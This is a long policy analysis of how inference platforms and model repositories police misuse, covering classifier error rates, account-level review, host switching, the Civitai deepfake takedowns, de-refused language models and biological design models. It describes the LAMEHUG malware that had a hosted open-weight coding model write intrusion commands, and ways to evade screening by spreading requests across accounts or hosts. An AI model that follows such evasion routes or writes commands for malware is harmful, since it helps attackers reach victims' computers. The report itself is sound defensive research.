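Microsoft says its software looks for recurring signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review. An AI model normally reviews the sample first, then authorised employees do so if necessary. Employees can open only content that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. Microsoft may then restrict or suspend the account. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS emails the account's owner with questions and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply.

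### What is on by default

The table compares two large platforms with two services that route requests to other hosts. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.

| Service | Checks on by default | What the customer can switch off | How long it keeps prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, open-weight models | Detection of CSAM in images | Broader filters are off until the customer sets them up | No retention required for abuse detection |
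| Microsoft, models it sells directly | Filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm; abuse monitoring | Filters and human review, but only with Microsoft's approval | Up to 30 days for abuse review (2025 figure for OpenAI models) |
| Hugging Face, routing | No content filter described | Nothing to switch off | Not kept; debugging logs without user data last up to 30 days |
| OpenRouter, routing | CSAM screening, announced for 27 October 2026 | Use of hosts that keep data | Not kept, unless the customer opts in or the content is possible CSAM |

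On Bedrock, AWS keeps classifier-flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and customers must agree to possible human review. The older Claude Opus 4.8 has no such requirement, according to AWS, so closed weights do not guarantee logging. The requirement comes from developers who insist on it, and nobody is in a position to insist for an open-weight model. Anthropic does not see the Fable 5 logs. AWS now reviews the content itself and treats the setting that allowed sharing with developers as obsolete.

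Microsoft's filtering protections are weaker for models it is less involved with. The models it sells directly include selected ones from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, according to Microsoft, and their filters stay on unless Microsoft approves a change. Partners' models that Microsoft hosts by the request also start with filters on, but the older version of its portal lets customers turn them off for individual models. Customers who run a model from the catalogue on dedicated machines have to connect and pay for a separate service if they want filtering. The catalogue has more than 1,900 models, most of them from partners and the community.

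Specialist platforms promise to keep very little customer data. DeepInfra deletes outputs once it has returned them, with short exceptions for generated images and bulk jobs. Mistral, which both develops and hosts open-weight models, offers zero retention to eligible pay-as-you-go customers for requests that need no stored history (*Zero data retention*). By contrast, OpenAI says customers of its own service need prior approval for zero retention and take on responsibility for their users' behaviour.

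For routed requests, Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* refers users to each host's own policy. A customer may therefore have to read two policies to find out who keeps a prompt. OpenRouter makes this easier by sorting hosts into tiers. If it cannot establish a host's policy, it assumes the host keeps prompts and trains on them.

A host can log requests to open-weight models. Since 18 October 2026, Google has required customers of its Vertex platform to accept that it may keep flagged prompts to Google models for up to 90 days. According to OpenRouter's documentation, Google may also keep data from requests to open-weight models on Vertex to prevent abuse.

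### What the filters look for

Default filters mostly target offensive content. Microsoft's filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and by default they block text of medium severity or worse. Microsoft's list of other guardrail risks includes attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, leaks of personal data and copying of protected text, but it has no separate category for malware or biological weapons, the main concern of frontier safety frameworks. A calmly worded request for help with a computer intrusion may therefore pass every default filter.

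A platform can add its own classifier, and several are free to download. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports how often each classifier flagged harmless text and how often it missed harmful text, averaged over several benchmarks. *RealGuard* (2026) reports the share of harmful requests and harmful answers that each one caught.

| Classifier | False alarms (Safety-Flag) | Misses (Safety-Flag) | Harmful requests caught (RealGuard) | Harmful answers caught (RealGuard) |
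|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 4.8% | 34.5% | 63.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | Not in the results | Not in the results | 63.6% | 52.5% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 13.1% | 10.9% | 90.5% | 72.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 3.8% | 50.2% | Not in the results | Not in the results |
| Aegis, 7 billion | 18.7% | 16.7% | Not in the results | Not in the results |

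The classifiers that raise few false alarms miss a third to a half of the harmful text, and those that miss less raise many more false alarms. All three classifiers in the RealGuard results did worse on answers than on requests. WildGuard's figures may overstate its performance, because RealGuard's benchmarks include WildGuard's own test set.

Using a large general-purpose model instead doesn't obviously help. In Safety-Flag, these models wrongly flagged 33% of harmless items on average and still missed 18% of harmful ones.

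Results also vary greatly with the subject. On medical questions, smaller versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both blocked more than 98% of harmful queries, according to *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026). Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of ordinary clinical questions, and ShieldGemma only 1.3%. ShieldGemma therefore did very well on this test, although it missed half the harmful material in another. Because published scores are unreliable guides to performance on a particular platform, each platform has to test the classifier on a labeled sample of its own traffic.

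### Ten million requests, a hundred of them harmful

Suppose a platform handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, a far lower false-alarm rate than any of those above.

true alarms = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

About one alarm in 112 is correct. If a reviewer needs a minute for each, reviewing a day's alarms takes 168 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Automatically blocking every flagged request avoids this work but turns away 10,000 legitimate requests a day, and the 90 harmful users learn that they should rephrase.

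At the rates Safety-Flag measured, Llama Guard 3 would catch about 66 of the 100 and raise 480,000 false alarms. Real traffic would probably produce fewer, because benchmarks contain many borderline questions and most real requests are for things like help with a spreadsheet. But the false-alarm rate would still have to fall almost fiftyfold to reach the 0.1% in the example.

Reviewing accounts instead of single requests makes the problem manageable. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and five of those accounts send all the harmful ones, 20 apiece. A harmful account gets about 18 correct flags in a day, while an honest account gets a false flag about once every ten days. If false flags occur at random, the chance that an honest account gets three or more in one day is about 0.015%, or about 15 accounts. A reviewer who looks only at accounts with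 at least three flags that day has about 20 to examine, including the five harmful ones.

The method loses much of its power when those assumptions fail. False alarms cluster on certain customers, such as a poison helpline or a security company, that will trip the same filter every day. This is tolerable because a reviewer can clear each such customer once and record why. A misuser who spreads 100 requests over 100 accounts is harder to deal with, because no account reaches three flags. Sign-up checks help even when they reveal nothing suspicious, because they make each extra account more trouble to open.

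Large customers pose a different problem because their traffic can hide misuse by a single user. An app that sends a million requests a day on behalf of its own users will produce about 1,000 false flags, and that number will vary by about 30 from day to day by chance. Eighteen real flags from one user would be too few to distinguish from this variation. The platform can solve this by requiring the app to label each request with a code that distinguishes its users without naming them. The platform could then count flags per user, and the app could look up the person behind a code if the platform raised a concern.

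### LAMEHUG

In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported an attack that used a hosted open-weight model. According to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), published by CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP, attackers sent government bodies emails that appeared to come from a ministry representative. The emails carried malware, which CERT-UA named LAMEHUG, that collected information about the victim's computer and copied documents. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

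The LAMEHUG malware used a language model to turn written task descriptions into commands for the infected computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which the malware reached through Hugging Face. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, confirms this. Alibaba was not involved in handling these requests and could not see them.

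The platform was in a better position, because any service that answers such a request can see the account it came from, the time it arrived, the sender's network address, the prompt and the answer. But a request to list the files on a computer looks like ordinary system administration, and a coding model is built to answer it. It would have contained nothing for any of Microsoft's four content filters to flag. A classifier trained to detect hacking might also have missed it, because the harm depended on whose computer would run the commands.

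The pattern across requests could have been more revealing. Malware may send nearly the same prompts from many unrelated networks, while an ordinary developer's prompts vary and come from a few places. In this case, some of the networks probably belonged to Ukrainian government bodies. A platform could detect such a pattern by counting similar requests per account and recording where they came from. It would not need the full text, only a short code calculated from each prompt that is the same whenever the wording is the same.

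After CERT-UA's warning, Hugging Face could also have cut off the accounts and searched its records for other victims. Under its current policy it doesn't store the text of routed requests, so that search would have to rely on its logs and whatever the hosts had kept.

Moderation would probably have inconvenienced these attackers without stopping them. The commands were simple enough for a programmer to write without a model, and the attackers could have run a 32-billion-parameter model on rented chips. Still, a state-linked group chose a mainstream service despite having alternatives, which suggests that platforms can find some serious misuse if they look for it.

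### The same model on different hosts

A user blocked by a filter on one platform can try the same model on another. Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied this market in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, using data from AI Ping, a Chinese request-routing service where several of them work. Of the 29 providers they observed in late 2025, 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. Most listed prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own price, but speed, reliability and the length of text a model would accept varied much more.

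Customers can move between hosts with little work. Li and colleagues tested 18 providers for compatibility and found that, on average, 12.2 of them offered a given model through an interface that copies OpenAI's. A customer who uses that interface may need to change only an address and a password in their program.

Li and colleagues list safety filters among the things that vary between hosts, but they did not measure safety. Evidence on safety comes from "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to pass on the output of official models, usually at a lower price or in countries the developer does not serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that these services' harmfulness scores ranged from 0.23 points below the official service's to nearly twice as high. Some of the services were not running the model they advertised, so filters alone can't explain the difference.

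A regulator could compare moderation across hosts cheaply by sending the same 400 test prompts to every host of one open-weight model and counting how many each answered. Since the weights are nominally the same, a large difference should come from the hosts' filters or settings. With 400 prompts, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of ten percentage points between two hosts. Smaller differences would need careful interpretation, because honest hosts don't all run a model in the same way.

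The regulator would also want to know that a host had not quietly switched models after the test. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to check this from the text of the answers. In tests on 26 honest services running two open-weight models through OpenRouter, the method wrongly flagged any one of them at most 6.9% of the time. When a host replaced 10% of its answers with another model's, the method detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The method is accurate enough for deciding which hosts to question, but not for imposing a fine.

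### Privacy, price and switching

Many companies don't want platforms to store their prompts, which may contain patient records or trade secrets, and a log of millions of prompts is an attractive target for thieves. When Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers who used them had to let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that "the neutrality is gone" and that AWS had become a mere passthrough. InfoQ (2026) describes how a customer could prevent every account in its organisation from choosing any setting except zero retention.

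Competitors noticed the complaints, and in August OpenAI announced a way to keep zero retention for its most advanced models. Axios contrasts this with Anthropic's policy in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its existing zero-retention checks examine each exchange separately and that some serious risks become visible only across several. Under the new system, prompts and answers stay on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related exchanges and reports to OpenAI only the type of problem and its severity.

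This weakens the claim that privacy and account-level review are incompatible. Hosts of open-weight models could more simply discard the text and keep a record of each flag with its category, time and account. In the example above, that would be about 10,000 short entries a day, or 900,000 over 90 days, which would be easy to store. But nobody could later check whether a flag was right, and Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" when it does not perform human review. As a compromise, hosts could keep the text of flagged requests only, so they would store no text from a company whose prompts never trigger the classifier.

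Money is probably a greater obstacle than privacy. A classifier with 8 billion parameters that processes every prompt and answer needs up to a quarter of the computation that a 32-billion-parameter model uses to answer the requests. The actual share is lower, because chips process existing text more efficiently than they generate new text. Li and colleagues calculate that routing requests for Qwen3-32B to cheaper hosts cut the bill by 37.8%, from 7,355 to 4,577 yuan, so a host that raised its price to pay for screening could lose business quickly. A classifier with one billion parameters would add only about 3% to the computation, so cost is a weak reason to have no classifier at all. Human reviewers are a separate expense, and a small host may have nobody to do the work.

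Routing services such as OpenRouter make it easy to choose a host that monitors less. An OpenRouter customer can tick a setting that excludes every host that might keep prompts to prevent abuse, and OpenRouter says this is the default for enterprise accounts that require zero retention. The setting is meant for honest companies with strict contracts, but someone with worse motives can also use it to find a host that doesn't log prompts. OpenRouter itself stores no prompts unless the customer agrees, and it offers a 1% discount to customers who let it use their prompts to improve the product. It does keep token counts and similar details for every request, so it could notice an account that switches hosts each time one refuses it.

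Most of the technology for better moderation already exists. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for overseeing inference and found that 15 had a commercial basis in production. These ratings hold only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. For open-weight models, cooperation is the doubtful condition, because a host that screens carefully pays for the screening and may lose customers to its competitors.

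### Shared reports and a minimum duty

Platforms could make switching between them less useful to attackers by warning each other about misuse. Companies already do this in child protection through Lantern, which AWS describes as a scheme for sharing signals of abuse such as digital fingerprints of known images, web addresses, account details and network addresses. A similar scheme for AI misuse could share the details of suspended accounts and fingerprints of prompts found in malware. After the LAMEHUG report, every host of a Qwen model could have checked incoming requests against the malware's prompts, although this would have worked only until the attackers changed the wording.

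Sharing only helps against people and tools that someone has already caught. It also spreads mistakes. If hosts shared every classifier flag, each host in the example would pass on about 10,000 false accusations a day, and a security researcher might lose access everywhere because one company misjudged them. Hosts should share a case only after a person has reviewed the account, tell the customer unless an investigation prevents it, and delete the entry after a fixed period. Network addresses need particular care because many innocent people can use the same one.

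Some safeguards already apply regardless of a customer's privacy settings. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible CSAM even for customers with zero retention, because the law requires it to report them. OpenRouter's announced screening also covers zero-retention traffic. Amazon says Bedrock automatically rejects and reports known CSAM. Customers evidently accept an exception to zero retention when it is narrow and common across the industry. But CSAM is unusually suited to such an exception, because software can match known images exactly and the material is never lawful, whereas a request about a virus or a software flaw may be legitimate.

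A legal minimum for every company that sells access to a model could ask for five things:

1. A working contact and a verified means of payment for each account, with user codes from customers who serve other people.
2. A classifier for a short list of severe harms, such as biological weapons and malware, which the customer cannot switch off without approval.
3. A record of flags for 90 days, with the text of flagged requests only.
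4. Human review of accounts that collect repeated flags, and an appeal for customers whom the platform suspends.
5. A report to a named authority when the review finds a serious threat.

A legal duty to screen would mainly remove the commercial disadvantage of screening, since every host the law covers would bear a similar cost. It would also end the inconsistency on Bedrock, where flagged requests to OpenAI's closed models are recorded but those to its open models need not be. Hospitals and security firms would need a quick way to get approval, or the duty would fall hardest on people doing useful work.

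A reporting duty also needs to specify what a report must contain. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025. The vast majority came from Amazon, which had found the material in its training data but could not supply enough information to make the reports actionable. For misuse of a model, a useful report would include the account, the times, the exact model, the flagged text and the reviewer's reasons.

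The law would have to cover small hosts too, because anyone can rent eight chips and start selling access to a model, and people who wanted to misuse models would go wherever the duty did not apply. Hosts too small to employ reviewers could pay a shared service. In the EU, legislators would have to reconcile compulsory screening with the Digital Services Act's ban on general monitoring duties, if inference platforms count as hosts under that Act. A national law would not cover foreign platforms or private machines. It would work best against people who use whatever service is convenient, and LAMEHUG suggests that professional attackers are sometimes among them.

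## Removing harmful models from public repositories

Anyone can avoid a platform's screening by downloading an open-weight model from a public repository and running it elsewhere. The company that runs the repository can delete a harmful model or make it harder to find, but it cannot control copies that people already have.

### What a repository controls

A repository can check files and accounts before an upload goes public. It controls what appears in its search results and trending lists, and it can require users to sign in or wait for approval before they can access a file. It also counts downloads, which are often the only public sign of a model's popularity, though a crude one.

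Hugging Face also runs "Spaces", demos that let visitors use a model in their browser. Deleting a Space immediately ends that use, while deleting a model's files only stops new downloads from that page.

The table compares three sites. The Hugging Face column relies partly on ConductAtlas, which last captured the policy in October 2026, when it was still dated April 2025. The Civitai column uses the company's *Policy Update* (2025) and, for minors, its policy as of late 2024.

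| | Hugging Face | Civitai | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it mainly hosts | Models of every kind | Image models | Software |
| Sexual images of real people | Bans sexual content made without explicit consent | Bans any depiction of a real person, sexual or not | Bans projects that support making them without consent |
| Minors | Bans all sexual content involving minors | Bans photorealistic depictions of minors | Bans projects that support making sexual material |
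| What it judges | The content, case by case | Whether the model or image is based on a real person | The project in context |

GitHub prohibits projects that "suggest in any way" the use of AI tools for the banned purposes. It considers how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains and which sites it links to. This is a sensible test for software because artists and abusers can use the same code.

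On Hugging Face, a report goes through these steps:

1. A user clicks "Report" on the model's page, chooses a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and describes the problem.
2. The report opens a public discussion, where the uploader can reply.
3. If the community flags a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers lowering its visibility, asking the uploader to make it private, or gating it.
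4. Hugging Face can also remove the model and suspend or close the account.
5. An uploader who disagrees can complain by email or go to a certified dispute body.

The public discussion described on Hugging Face's *Moderation* page works well for a model that is broken or badly documented, but not for a woman who finds a model of herself, because her report would draw attention to it. The company also generally leaves disputes to users. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) describes consent as a core value but promises "intervening only when necessary".

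### A small file that depicts one person

A general image model can draw a woman in a park, but it usually can't draw a particular woman whom few people have heard of. An add-on file can teach it her face. The most common kind is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Each layer of the image model contains a large table of numbers, *W*. The creator leaves *W* unchanged and trains two narrow tables, *B* and *A*, whose product the software adds to it:

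*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it holds 4 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold 64,000, or 1.6% as many. The resulting files are small enough that people can easily copy thousands of them. Each file contains no photographs and does nothing until someone loads it alongside the general model.

*Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), counted the Civitai models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. It found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads, an average of about 430 each. LoRAs made up 80% of them. The models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two a mixed group. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

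Hawkins and colleagues then hand-labelled 15,349 models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They judged that 2,081 were meant to depict identifiable people, about 96% of them women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these and Hugging Face 197.

They also found that Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual images of real people but not the models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest example pictures. Few uploaders said openly what their models were for. Only 0.1% of the celebrity models were tagged "nsfw" (not safe for work), although 14.5% were tagged "sexy".

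For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so the study can't show how many downloads led to sexual pictures. The total seems sound, because Wagner and Cetinic (2025) reached nearly the same number with a different method in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. They used Civitai's "person of interest" flag and found 33,804 add-on files in January 2025, about 15% of the site's total. They then used three language models to help match the files to 8,243 named people. The true number is probably higher, since the method could recognise only people with a public record.

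### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

Civitai sells a virtual currency, Buzz, which users could offer as a reward for models or images they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 asked for depictions of real people. In 24 of those requests, the example images had one of Civitai's adult ratings, despite its ban on explicit deepfakes.

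Most creators of celebrity models earned almost nothing. Hawkins and colleagues estimated that these creators received roughly $1,500 in tips in total, or about four cents per model. Ending creators' pay would therefore have deterred few of them. Civitai, however, needed to accept credit card payments.

In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes. It also stopped content about real people from earning money and made it harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site still lost its card processor and had to stop taking card payments from 23 May.

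On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, "regardless of context or rating". It said this was required to continue talks with specialist payment companies. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to Maiberg (2025) in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai explained in a later post that card payments had returned, but only on a separate safe-for-work version of the site.

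The ban removed at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Some had been public since late 2022. Payment companies got them removed in about a month, after complaints and press reports had failed to do so for more than two years.

### What reappeared elsewhere

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and volunteers used that time to organise an archive. By July they had put more than 5,000 of the deleted models, about a tenth of the total, on Hugging Face under uninformative names such as "Test model". A separate website listed whom each file depicted. The archive may include many of the most popular models, and other copies were surely on private computers.

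A reporter found the 5,000 models on Hugging Face by matching them against a spreadsheet from Wagner and Cetinic that listed each deleted model's digital fingerprint. Hugging Face could run the same check on every upload, which would catch exact copies even if they had been renamed. The check would miss altered files, so it would work best against bulk copying.

404 Media (2025) reports that other creators moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site. In July, Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic and celebrity models, again because of pressure from payment processors. Creators had been able to move their models when one site came under pressure, but they began to run out of convenient alternatives as the pressure spread to several sites.

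Archives are harder to influence. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites for image models advertised for purposes that the main repositories prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, counting copies and versions separately. One archive, which publishes no content policy, listed 8,318 of these models, and 997 of those (12%) were still available after disappearing from Civitai.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of "nudification" threads on the forum 4chan, reports a much higher share. Nearly all the models for generating sexual content shared there came through a single archive, and 63% of the models on that archive had been deleted from their original site at least once. Differences in the samples probably explain most of the gap. Wang and colleagues counted everything from fan art to gore, while the 4chan users were looking for the material that repositories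 are most likely to remove.

Wang and colleagues also found a surge of entries on the archive dated 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. They suggest the new policy may have influenced where developers chose to publish. But every harmful model they found on the archive was a copy from another site, so the surge seems more likely to have come from volunteers copying models in bulk than from thousands of developers deciding to publish there within a day.

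The copies also came from relatively few accounts, as just 424 had uploaded the 3,820 Hugging Face model files that the archive linked to. About 80% of the folders holding these files had no description or an empty one, so a passing user is unlikely to report the files. Acting against the accounts would be far more efficient than waiting for reports on each file.

### Whether fewer people use a model after its removal

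Nobody can simply compare downloads before and after, because a site's counter stops when it deletes the page. The remaining evidence is indirect.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026) tracked the sharing of such tools on 4chan and found a brief rise in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's ban. The study treats this as possible displacement, but a brief rise on one forum is a small response to the loss of 50,000 models.

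On Civitai, one user counted 12% fewer published images in the first four days of July than in the same days of the previous four months (*Beyond the Peak*, 2025). The count includes every kind of image and covers only four days, one of them an American holiday, so it provides almost no evidence about deepfakes.

The number of openly advertised models of real people may have fallen substantially. Wang and colleagues, whose data run to May 2026, found only 935 across all eight sites, compared with more than 34,000 on Civitai alone before the ban. The two studies searched differently, and a keyword search would miss a file called "Test model", though anyone without the right link would miss it too.

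Better evidence that convenience matters comes from people who never download a model. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the nonprofit AI Forensics, ran image-editing apps (Spaces) on Hugging Face for a week in 2026 that returned only an error message. The apps received 1,081 different requests, and a language model classified 73% as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (roughly 650) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% (roughly 50) targeted a minor.

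Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound, because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. The figure could also be too high, because people who had failed elsewhere may have tried one Space after another, while someone restoring a family photograph would have had less reason to keep looking. The researchers also could not tell how many of the pictured people were real.

Even so, hundreds of people or more apparently chose a free browser tool over installing a model. Hugging Face could stop this kind of use by closing a Space or adding a filter to it. The auditors used a language model to review the code of popular Spaces and found output checks in only 3% and input checks in none. Seven of the nine leading image-editing models they tested complied with a simple request to undress an artificial person. Two days after the audit came out, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of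 the US Congress questioned in a letter what Hugging Face was doing to protect women and children.

Removal therefore probably does little to deter committed users, who have copies or know where to find them, but deters casual users much more. Casual users matter because most victims are not celebrities. Recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of the requests in the experiment. Someone acting on impulse against a classmate may give up if the tool takes an evening to set up.

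Removing a model from a repository also leaves copies running on commercial services. Wang and colleagues found that one inference provider offered access to 3,928 of the harmful models they identified, so repositories would need to send removal notices to such companies as well as to each other.

### Language models altered to refuse less

People also upload altered versions of open-weight language models that refuse fewer requests. Researchers have measured these much less thoroughly than image models, and they are hard to count accurately. One altered model may appear in many folders in different sizes and formats, and a search by name misses models whose uploaders don't mention the change.

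Wang and colleagues found one such model in use in a role-play chat program on GitHub. The program combined an altered version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with an image model made for sexual content, and one of its characters was described as 17 years old. Each model might have seemed tolerable on its own page, but the combination was dangerous, and only GitHub was in a position to see it.

The sites' rules fit altered language models poorly. Hugging Face requires uploaders to minimise the risk that their content "could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material". Read strictly, this could cover any capable model that no longer refuses such requests, but the company decides case by case. GitHub's rule on synthetic media mentions language models, but it covers only child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda and non-consensual sexual images. A model altered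 to answer questions about hacking or weapons would not break this rule if its description were neutral.

There are decent reasons to tolerate altered models. Researchers compare them with the originals to learn how refusals work, and security teams need help with tasks that ordinary models sometimes refuse. Deleting an altered language model would also achieve less than deleting a model of a particular person. A model of a person requires someone to collect photographs of that victim, while one altered language model serves every user and every purpose and is often easy to replace. Leaving altered models out of trending lists and restricting access to the most capable ones would deter some casual users and hinder research much less than deletion would.

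### Laws on images and on the models that make them

Most laws in this area apply to the person who makes or shares an image, and some apply to the site that displays it, but few clearly apply to a site that hosts only the model.

| Law | Site that hosts the images | Site that hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Probably only has to remove sexual example pictures |
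| UK Online Safety Act | Must deal with illegal intimate images | Same duty for images; unclear for the file |
| EU Digital Services Act | Must act on a valid notice of illegal content | Must act if the model itself is illegal content |
| EU ban on "nudifier" systems | Not its main target | Covers systems; unclear for a lone add-on file |

The procedure under the American law is simple for an image host. *New Policy* (2026), from the subscription site Fanvue, lets the depicted person or a representative request removal by email. Fanvue promises to meet the deadline and to take reasonable steps against similar copies and re-uploads. On a model repository, the same request might remove the example pictures but leave the LoRA, the file that can make thousands more, because it is a set of numbers and not an "intimate visual depiction".

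British law first made it an offence to share non-consensual intimate deepfakes. Hawkins and colleagues note criticism that the Online Safety Act did not cover making them, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since made it an offence to create or request one. These offences apply to the users of image generators. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, would also make it an offence to make, possess or supply an image generator designed for child sexual abuse material. Because that offence targets the model directly, a repository should check its final wording and whether it is in force.

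In the EU, a 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making manipulated sexual images of people and publishing them without consent. A newer ban, part of a package that amends the AI Act, prohibits AI systems that are designed to create such images or lack reasonable safeguards against creating them. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the European Parliament approved the ban on 16 June 2026, to apply from 2 December, but the Council of the EU had not yet adopted it when they wrote in July. If the ban is now in force, it would obviously apply to a Space that undresses people, but it is less clear whether it covers an add-on file that does nothing by itself.

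Every model on a public repository has a web address that can be cited in a notice under the Digital Services Act. It is difficult to show that the file is illegal, but this would be much easier if supplying harmful models were a specific offence.

### What removal costs

A repository that deleted everything Wang and colleagues counted would remove a lot of lawful work. Their definition of harm comes from the sites' own policies and covers 17,499 models with sexualised poses or props and 9,065 that may infringe copyright, many of them fan art, but only 935 that depict real people and 1,105 that involve minors in sexual contexts. (A model can be in several categories.) Consensual adult images are legal in many countries, and Bouchaud and Semenzin say they do not object to them.

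Payment companies decide what to prohibit based on their own business risk. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* describes how Fansly, a site for adult creators, effectively banned the furry subculture after payment processors classified some pictures of human-like animals as simulated bestiality. Artists who lose their income this way have no court or regulator to appeal to. Payment pressure is a fast remedy when a site ignores serious abuse, but these problems make it a poor way to decide which adult material to allow.

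Civitai's ban also covers harmless and political images. Two of the deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to mock. Letting platforms decide case by case has problems too. 404 Media reported that Hugging Face had removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but not similar ones of Joe Biden.

A narrower rule would ban models of identifiable people that are designed or promoted for making sexual images, and require proof of consent for other realistic models of private individuals. It could still allow satire of public figures. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest that repositories ask for evidence of consent before hosting a model. This would put the work on the uploader and spare victims from having to search for models of themselves.

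Deletion can also destroy evidence that researchers and police need. The repository can avoid this by keeping a restricted record of each deleted model's name, fingerprint, uploader and download count.

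## Overseeing biological models and recommender systems

Moderators who review images and classifiers that judge written requests don't help much with biological design models, which take in and return strings of letters that stand for DNA or protein. Recommender systems also have no written prompts for a classifier to judge. The two kinds of system need very different oversight, because biological models are mostly small and come from universities, while the big recommenders fill whole data centers and belong to a few well-known companies.

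### What a biological design model does

DNA is written in four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, predicts the next letter from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters, and it can process a million at once, according to *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026).

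A biologist can have Evo 2 continue a sequence and so write new DNA, or use it to judge a mutation by comparing two probabilities:

score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence)

A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation disrupts something evolution has preserved, which may help explain a patient's illness. Other models design proteins. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) describes esmGFP, a fluorescent protein designed entirely by AI. Its sequence differs greatly from any natural one, but it glowed when researchers tested it.

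These abilities are uneven. Evo 2 could not distinguish DNA elements that help fold a chromosome from random controls, and did not reliably generate sequences that would fold correctly.

### Why rules for language models miss them

Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters, so its training took about

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's training compute is under a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a 45th of California's. It exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, but Evo 2 probably falls outside that category too, because it generates neither language nor images.

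Most biological models are far smaller. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts their typical size between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and their reported training compute between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP. An H100 at 40% utilisation could finish the smallest of these runs in about four minutes. Epoch AI also thinks a lack of good data limits progress more than a lack of compute does, so a lower compute threshold would not pick out the dangerous models.

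Universities produce most of the published models. University laboratories have no frontier safety frameworks and usually no staff responsible for writing them. About 58% of the models come with public code for running them, and only 3.8% are available solely through an API, where the developer could monitor their use.

Frontier labs may regain some visibility into the use of biological design tools when their own models operate them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, examines that combination. An agent could run a design tool for someone who lacks the skill to use it, which increases the risk, but that person would have to describe the goal in words. If the agent is a closed model, its developer can screen the request.

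### The viruses left out of Evo 2

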